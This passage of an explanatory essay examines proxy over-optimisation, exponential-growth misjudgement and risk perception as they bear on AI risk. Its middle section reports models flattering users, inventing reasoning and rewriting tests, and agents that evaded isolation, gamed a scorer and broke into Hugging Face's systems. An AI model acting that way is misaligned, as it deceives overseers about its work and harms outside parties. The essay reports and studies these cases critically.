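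Suppose the judge has a defect that makes it add a random bonus of hundreds or thousands of points when a reply contains certain phrases. One reply in a thousand contains such a phrase, whether the reply is good or bad.

| Replies compared | True quality of the winner, sound judge | True quality of the winner, defective judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
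| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

The phrase hardly ever appears among ten replies. Among a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one reply contains it, and such a reply wins regardless of its quality, which is zero on average. Among ten thousand, the phrase is almost certain to appear, so the company does no better than if it had picked a reply at random. Testing the judge beforehand on a hundred replies would probably not reveal the flaw, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would contain the phrase.

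The defect is a crude picture of an error with a heavy tail, where extreme values are rare but much less so than on a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives no better value than not selecting at all. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, that value can keep rising without limit. They also show that a common safeguard, penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour, does not rule out the first outcome.

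In the cases so far, the worst outcome is wasted effort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish this from active harm, which becomes possible when the largest errors occur in the worst options. For example, the phrase that fools the judge might appear mostly in replies that ignore the customer's question. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied cases where error and value depend on each other. If both follow bell curves, and value varies more than error does, optimisation still improves the real goal. But they also constructed a heavy-tailed example in which the real goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. It fell faster when the tail was lighter, so heavier tails don't always do more damage.

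Choosing options by a measure can backfire even when its correlation with the goal is 0.9, which most people would call excellent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is that, if the errors are heavy-tailed, this can happen when such a measure is used to select anything narrower than the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% needs a correlation of about 0.99995. Picking the best of 1,000 replies is more selective still, since it means taking the top 0.1%.

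This arithmetic explains how a sensible person could come to trust proxies too much, but it doesn't show that people do. A psychologist could test whether they do by showing participants the support desk's figures from the early months and asking them to predict what would happen to real value.

### What happens when researchers push a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of the gap between a proxy and the real goal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models that are now small and old. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model against it. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far this optimisation could go before people liked the answers less. Asking enough people would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of the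 people and trained smaller reward models, which served as proxies, to imitate its preferences.

As they optimised against a proxy, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they used best-of-n, the curve followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R$ is the improvement in the large model's score and $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The constant $\alpha$ gives the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ how soon the losses catch up. The best point is $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. They chose this formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question and then checked it with up to 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through existing data.

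Gao and colleagues note that independent errors on a bell curve could not have caused the fall in real value, since real value would then have kept rising. Something else must have been wrong with the proxies, such as errors with heavier tails or errors that depended on the quality of the answer. Larger proxies and more data both helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, which goes against the simple idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy more. However, this result compares only two sizes, both small by current standards.

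The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, which might seem to leave no proxy to exploit. The researchers, who used GPT-4 to judge the answers, tried correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, but this did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

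Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models and mostly found light ones, which is reassuring about the worst case. They are less comfortable assuming that a reward model's errors are independent of the answer's quality, because they think the errors probably depend on it. They also warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

Another natural hope is that enough human feedback would make the proxy accurate. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The improvement that a developer can achieve grows roughly as

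$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the feedback and $K$ is how far the developer lets the model move from its original behaviour. They tested the rule with a model of 70 billion parameters standing in for people and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it fitted very closely.

More feedback therefore helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. A developer who increases $K$ beyond what the feedback supports risks making the answers worse. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve, which is close to what the company did with its standard replies.

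### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Experiments with stand-ins for people don't show whether anything similar happens in systems that people use. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a post called "Recent frontier models are reward hacking", cited in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the main forms of reward hacking. Models pad their answers because raters tend to prefer longer ones, and they flatter users by agreeing with them. If only the final answer to a problem earns credit, a model that guesses correctly and invents a chain of reasoning scores as well as one that worked the answer out. Models that write and run software have sometimes rewritten the tests meant to check their work.

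Other cases are harder to classify. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that is asked to speed up a program and produces code that passes every test but fails on an input nobody tried. The model may have exploited a weakness in the tests or just made a mistake they didn't catch, and the customer gets a broken program in both cases.

Most of these failures are nuisances, and developers can often fix them once they notice. In a more serious incident in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

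About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by deceiving the automatic scorer. The agents could produce the required answers by an unintended route, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main motive for the attack seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked, and stealing answers mattered less.

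Unlike the support system in the ticket story, the agents in this incident reasoned about the scorer explicitly and at length, and shared what they learned. A developer can no longer assume a system will find a proxy's flaw only by accident.

The incident is weaker evidence about how often this happens. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that took part were a minority, and impossible tasks are an unusual trigger. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motivation largely from their written reasoning, which may be an incomplete record, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. Still, this was an actual intrusion at a real company, whereas most of the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded took place in artificial settings.

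### Midas, the broom, the paperclips and the boat

People usually explain misspecified goals to the public with one of a few familiar stories. In one, King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because his food did too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use him as an example of an incomplete objective, since he asked for one of the things he wanted and left out the others. But Midas discovered the problem at his next meal, whereas the support desk improved for a long time first. He also comes across as greedy and a bit stupid, so a listener may decide that a sensible person would have worded the wish better.

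The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, can't make it stop and floods the house. It is the only one of the four stories that is mostly about losing control. It suggests that the remedy is expertise, because the apprentice has only forgotten a spell that his master knows, and the master comes home in time. In the argument about AI catastrophe, even the experts may not know how to stop the system.

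The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, sums up stories about wishes as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". That describes the ticket system well, but not goal misgeneralisation, where people may not even get what they ask for, as when the agent in the video game ran past the coin. Someone who learned about the problem from these stories will expect the right wording to solve it.

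The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. The story shows that an AI can be dangerous without hating anyone, but it sounds absurd because no company would give an immensely powerful machine such an order. The objectives that companies actually use sound reasonable. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulations. Few people would find this objective absurd, but it also leaves things out.

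In 2016, researchers at OpenAI reported on an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared, without ever finishing the race. This example shows that a proxy can fail in a real program, not only in a story about wishes. But the failure was funny, harmless and obvious to anyone watching, and the next one might be none of these. The agent also had no knowledge of boats or races, so someone hearing the example could reasonably blame the failure on ignorance and expect a system that understands racing to finish the race.

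### Would a capable model know what people meant?

Language models can explain what a race is for. They have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including the story of Midas and many discussions of its moral. The objection is that a model able to take over the world could surely work out that nobody wants to become paperclips. GPT-4o's refusal of Thorstad's tumour plan supports this objection.

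The objection is right that models can understand what people mean, and this makes some of the stories out of date. A present-day model given Midas's wish in writing would probably ask about the food. But a model can understand what people want and still pursue something else. A salesman on commission may know that a customer doesn't need the extended warranty and sell it anyway, and his knowledge of what customers want makes him better at selling. Likewise, if training rewards closed support tickets, a system that understands customers well may use that understanding to find the reply that makes them give up.

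The Hugging Face incident is the best available example of the difference. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents joined because they believed finding a way to cheat would be widely useful, and because they were generally inclined to help the other agents. Explaining what OpenAI really wanted would have added little to what they knew.

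Nobody has established why the agents behaved like this. Training that rewarded passing a scorer by any means could have caused it, but so could other things, including the influence of hundreds of other agents doing the same. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this behaviour. Until someone does, the incident is good evidence that a system can know what people want and act against it, but much weaker evidence that misspecified rewards are the cause.

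Defenders of the objection can reply that if a model knows what people want, developers should have it judge the answers and use training to reward whatever it approves of. Many developers already do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that the objective then becomes one model's estimate of what people want, including its blind spots, and that the model in training can learn to produce whatever the judge rates highly. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a better judge delays this problem. The defective judge in the example above shows why a rare flaw can still determine the outcome when the search is wide enough.

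Marklund and colleagues argue that if a highly capable system pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences to make it safe. Human writing might contain much of that information, but having it in the model's general knowledge does not change what training rewards unless it also gets into the objective. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results. Similarly, the support desk did best when it had used its idle hours and gone no further.

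Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest replacing the single score with many separate requirements, each with a pass mark that a system would earn nothing extra for exceeding. Developers would keep some requirements out of training and use them to check whether the system had learned what the others had in common. If the company had stopped giving credit after five hours of closing, the support desk would have had no incentive to take time away from solving problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that somebody still has to choose requirements that reflect what people want, and that they cannot yet tell when success on known requirements will carry over to unknown ones.

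## Why fast growth and sudden new capabilities are misjudged

How much time there is to improve a system's objective before the system does anything important depends on how fast the system improves. A manager who accepts that closed tickets are a poor objective for a support system may still see no hurry, because the system handles only small problems and its mistakes are small too.

Suppose the system can now handle problems that would take a human technician one hour, and four months later it can handle two-hour problems. If the manager draws a straight line, the system gains an hour every four months and will handle seven-hour problems two years after the first test. If the length of problem it can handle doubles every four months instead, it doubles six times in two years and reaches 64 hours. Both predictions fit the first two tests. Even after eight months, one predicts three hours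 and the other four, a difference the manager could easily put down to chance.

### Continuing a curve by eye

In a classic experiment published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked what it would reach in 1979. Ninety percent of the answers were less than half the correct figure.

An early follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes such answers with a simple formula. If the real series grows by a factor of $e^b$ at every step, people continue it as if the factor were $\alpha e^{\beta b}$, where $\alpha$ is about 1 and $\beta$ is usually below 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the imagined series takes five steps to grow as much as the real one does in one. A manager who followed this formula would treat a doubling every four months as a doubling every twenty. Having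 seen one hour become two, the manager would expect four hours at the end of the two years, even less than the straight line gives. The follow-up also found that showing people more of the series did not help.

A growing population can be described by the number of people per square kilometre, which rises, or by the land available to each person, which falls. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller errors when growth was presented as a falling series, and about a quarter of those who saw the falling series as numbers answered correctly.

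The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers study the bias when the answers mattered. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked people to guess the number of American cases on each day of a week in March 2020. Randomly chosen participants first read that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget that the spread speeds up. Their guesses curved upwards more than the others' did. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated an American experiment of this kind in November 2020 with German students, chosen because the bias seemed least likely among them. The bias was about as strong as in the American experiment. A short explanation reduced it, and students who read the explanation were also more willing to accept limits on social contact.

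The wording of the question also affects people's estimates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described a disease that started with just under a thousand cases and asked participants to estimate how far it would have spread after 30 days. They told one group the daily percentage growth in cases and another how long cases took to double. Each question received between 102 and 116 answers per group.

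| Question | Median answer, given the daily percentage | Median answer, given the doubling time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Cases avoided by slowing the faster spread to the slower one | 8,600 | 82,000 | about 985,000 |

People's estimates were much better when growth was described in doubling times. Even so, the median answer for the faster-spreading disease was only about a quarter of the true figure, and people were worst at judging what slowing the growth would achieve.

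Knowing about the bias does not seem to prevent it. In an experiment described in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the people who had to estimate case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic for a price. The amount they would pay had little to do with how much the help improved their answers, which suggests that they did not know where their errors came from. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found the misconception even among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

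These experiments are solid evidence about how people judge number series and epidemics, but none of them covered AI. Participants were also shown a series, or at least a growth rate. Most people have never seen comparable figures for AI and judge it by the last AI system they used, so they may underestimate its progress without misjudging any curve. The bias can explain their error only if AI capabilities grow exponentially on some scale that matters.

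### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known scale is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

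The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that an agent typically finishes the ones it can do several times faster than a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

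In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although it later corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. A one-hour horizon would grow in two years to about 11 hours at the older rate and nearly 300 hours at the newer one. So even someone who understands exponential growth can be wrong by a factor of almost 30 if they extrapolate from the wrong period.

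The measurements have also become less certain as the models have improved. METR can only find the task length at which a model starts to fail if it has tasks the model fails, and it is running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the others. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

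On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

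The length of the horizon depends heavily on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a similar method to another benchmark and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, but a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Equal multiples of the horizon may also not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart could partly reflect how human working time relates to difficulty for a machine.

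### Abilities that seem to appear overnight

A manager who estimates the growth rate correctly can still be surprised when a particular ability appears. Suppose the support system has failed every time the company asked it to move a customer's data to a new server. The manager concludes that the system can't do the job, but six months later it does it reliably.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, and the name stuck. As *Emergence* (2025) recounts, they began with tasks given to the model as an instruction or a few examples, without further training. On some of these tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. If abilities arrive this way, we can learn little about what larger models will do by testing small ones.

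Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring, for instance, gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the curves became smooth when Schaeffer's team used measures that reflect small improvements, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text.

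To illustrate their argument, suppose moving the customer's data takes 20 steps, any wrong step makes the job fail, and errors at different steps are independent. If the system gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the job with probability $p^{20}$.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
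| 99% | 82% |

Someone who looks only at finished jobs sees every job fail while accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80%. The rise from 90% to 99% is less than a third as large, but it makes success normal instead of occasional.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a test of 19 models on problems that required several steps of reasoning. Scores stayed near zero until the computation used in training reached about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and then rose sharply. The researchers then used the weaker models to predict how accurate the five best would be at each step. The predictions were good for every step except the last. In one group of problems, the last step was a simple division, which is unlikely to require a skill that only the largest models have, so the researchers suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

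The metric does not seem to explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls to a certain point, and that smoother metrics do not remove this threshold. Lu and colleagues, cited in the same paper, attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother metrics flatten some jumps but not others. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. An average over many such runs would rise gradually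 even though no single run did.

The dispute matters less than it seems for predicting new capabilities. In the data-moving example, the improvement is smooth throughout, but the manager could have foreseen the change only by measuring the accuracy of each step, knowing that the job had 20 steps, and raising the per-step accuracy to the twentieth power. Researchers can usually make this calculation after a jump, when they know which ability to examine. The customers care whether their data arrives, and an all-or-nothing score measures that correctly.

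The same arithmetic connects sudden abilities to time horizons. If every step has the same chance $p$ of success, a system has an even chance of completing a job of $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. This is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Someone who asks a chatbot short questions would hardly notice the improvement from 99% to 99.9%, although it makes jobs ten times as long feasible. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not predict any system's performance.

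### Forecasts by people who knew the trend

Experts on AI progress make errors too, though usually not by assuming linear growth. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

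Claude Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, came out within weeks. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours by December. She had assumed exponential progress but relied mainly on the slower, longer-term trend. Starting at five hours and doubling every 89 days would have given about 86 hours by the end of the year.

Her forecast is hard to score, however. Given the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the true horizon in February could have been as low as 5 hours, and METR could not reliably distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 100-hour one with the tasks it was using. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which is better evidence that she had guessed low.

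Experts also expected less acceleration than METR later estimated at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. After 11 weeks examining internal data there, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Greenblatt's estimate was probably too low, but this is not certain because the top of his range meets the bottom of METR's.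 Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of it.

Other forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, described AI progress leading to superhuman systems. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that in the scenario's fast version, AI could by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months. He cites a recent estimate by Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week. Yet thezvi considers METR's twofold speed-up several months ahead of the same scenario. *AI 2027* may therefore have overestimated how quickly task length would grow and underestimated the pace of research.

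Commentators picked these cases because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts err or in which direction. They do show that someone can understand exponential growth well and still be wrong by a wide margin.

### When the trend may not hold

Some people who expect slower progress have looked at the same charts and doubt that they measure what matters, so they are not necessarily making the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria found.

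In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The evidence that progress has accelerated has the same limitation. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can therefore train on the results. It warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

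Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, and a simple calculation supports him. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR measured an 80% horizon of around 4 hours. METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability, which it has not measured. If so, the shorter horizons at high reliability would delay powerful systems, but those horizons would still grow at a similar rate.

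Naam also disputes the growth rate. He calculates from the companies' own data that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. If task length doubled every four months in real work too, agents would handle tasks 33 times as long in about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026, so the gap between real work and the benchmark estimates was widening.

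OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which implies that the length of task they could complete at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend, though it may be much slower than the recent one. The results also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

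A trend can also be exponential for a while and then slow down. Schonger and Sele note that most things that grow exponentially eventually meet a limit, so a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, may describe them better in the long run. In the pandemic, for example, the rule that cases double every three days was a good guide in March 2020 to the following week. Applied for seven weeks, it would have taken 5,000 cases to nearly the whole American population.

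METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also says that when only the early part of such a curve is available, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Suppose the support system's task length starts at one hour and at first nearly doubles every four months, but can never exceed 40 hours. If it follows a logistic curve, the test after four months would give 1 hour 57 minutes instead of the two hours expected from exact doubling, a difference no real test would detect. After two years the system would handle 25-hour problems. The manager who drew a straight line would have expected about seven hours, and a colleague who had learned to think in doublings would have expected 64.

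## How nuclear risk differs, and where it is just as abstract

The manager needs a forecast to know whether the support system will ever matter, whereas people already know what a nuclear weapon can do because two of them destroyed cities in 1945. People who say that AI risk is hard to grasp intuitively usually have this contrast in mind. They are partly right, but they confuse how frightening a danger is with how well people understand it. Psychologists have studied fear of such dangers for almost fifty years, though they have studied fear of nuclear power far more than fear of nuclear weapons or AI.

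### How people rate hazards

Far more people die in car crashes than from nuclear power, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to explain such differences. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to handguns, on nine scales of seven points each. The scales covered such things as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once.

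*What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 American adults in 2013 and found that people see reactors and cars very differently.

| What a score of 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People face the risk involuntarily | 5.08 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Personal skill can prevent harm | 2.19 | 4.41 | 4.32 |
| It kills many people at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 3.19 |
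| People dread it | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 4.16 |
| Death comes later | 4.39 | 2.23 | 3.59 |
| Those exposed don't know the risk | 3.59 | 2.14 | 2.99 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
| The risk is old | 3.73 | 5.70 | 5.33 |

The nine scales overlap. Hazards that people dreaded were usually also ones they expected to be fatal, and when they thought those exposed knew little about a risk, they usually thought science knew less about it too. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce such overlaps. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the scores: dread risk, which is how terrible and uncontrollable a hazard seems, and unknown risk, which is how unfamiliar and unobservable it seems. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues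 (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*, add that researchers have repeatedly found a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

In 1978, nuclear power's ratings were far from those of almost everything else on both main dimensions, dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had fallen to 10th of the 30 items on unknown risk, but people still dreaded it more than any other item.

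The original study came out a year before the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and eight years before Chernobyl, so people dreaded nuclear power before the disasters they now associate with it. They may have carried the feeling over from the bomb, though the ratings cannot show this. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only figures for its risk and did not know which technology the figures described, so the name itself seems to lower support.

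In the 2013 ratings, perceived risk rose with dread and fell, by about the same amount, as hazards became more unknown. Handguns, whose dangers are well understood, were rated the riskiest. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* likewise concludes that novelty matters little in how people perceive risk. However, Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that newer hazards seemed riskier when they held the other eight scales constant. Such estimates are fragile because there were only 30 hazards and the nine scales overlap.

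The two-dimensional map of dread and unknown risk is also less well supported than its fame suggests. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), people rated 1,004 sources of risk on the same nine scales. One broad dimension, mostly dread, explained far more of the variation in ratings than any other. The second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and did not match unknown risk well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that American ratings of Covid-19, mpox and their vaccines did not always separate into dread and unknown risk either.

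Critics and defenders also disagree about how much the scales explain. According to *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm*, the scales leave most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, whereas Hussain and colleagues predicted 82% of it. Part of this gap may arise because Hussain and colleagues predicted each hazard's average rating, which hides disagreements between individuals. The method therefore explains why the public fears reactors more than bicycles better than it explains why some people fear reactors and others do not.

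### Where AI falls on the same scales

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey in which 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rated seven digital hazards: malware, phishing, identity theft, theft of passwords and other credentials, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet and generative AI. Generative AI was the only one that scored high on both dread and unknown risk, and people found it unfamiliar whatever their expertise in cybersecurity.

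Yet the same people rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards. Dread was moderate for all seven, and most of the others also fell on the high-dread side of the map, so AI stood out mainly for being unknown. Across the seven, perceived risk correlated with dread but only weakly with unknown risk. This agrees with the American ratings and suggests that people can find AI strange without considering it dangerous.

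However, the study is weak evidence about how people see misaligned AI. Participants read a definition of generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT among the examples, but they read nothing about systems that pursue goals. They also didn't rate any nuclear hazard, so the two positions cannot be compared directly. The ratings that Hussain and colleagues collected would allow a comparison, but only between AI in general and nuclear energy. In a fair test, the same people would rate both nuclear war and loss of control over an AI system.

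Everyday usefulness may be one reason why generative AI seemed so safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a pattern across several technologies that people see the more useful ones as safer. A chatbot that helps with homework gives people a reason to like AI, whereas a nuclear warhead gives them no such everyday help. However, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between usefulness and perceived safety among their 30 hazards, so this explanation is only a possibility.

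### Examples that come to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1973, asked people whether K appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most chose the first, although K is more common as the third. Words that begin with K are easier to think of.

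Recent news could have the same effect on judgements of risk. In July 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. The following month, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated private flying and handguns about two points closer to "kills many at once" than participants had in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest availability as a cause, but stress that both samples were small and that they cannot prove it. Ratings of nuclear power moved slightly the other way, although the Fukushima accident had happened only two years earlier.

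If people judge risks partly by how easily they come to mind (availability), nuclear war should seem a greater threat than AI, because people can picture a mushroom cloud but have no catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system to remember. A 2023 YouGov poll cited by Rethink Priorities (2024) fits this prediction. Asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, about 55% of Americans chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI or robots.

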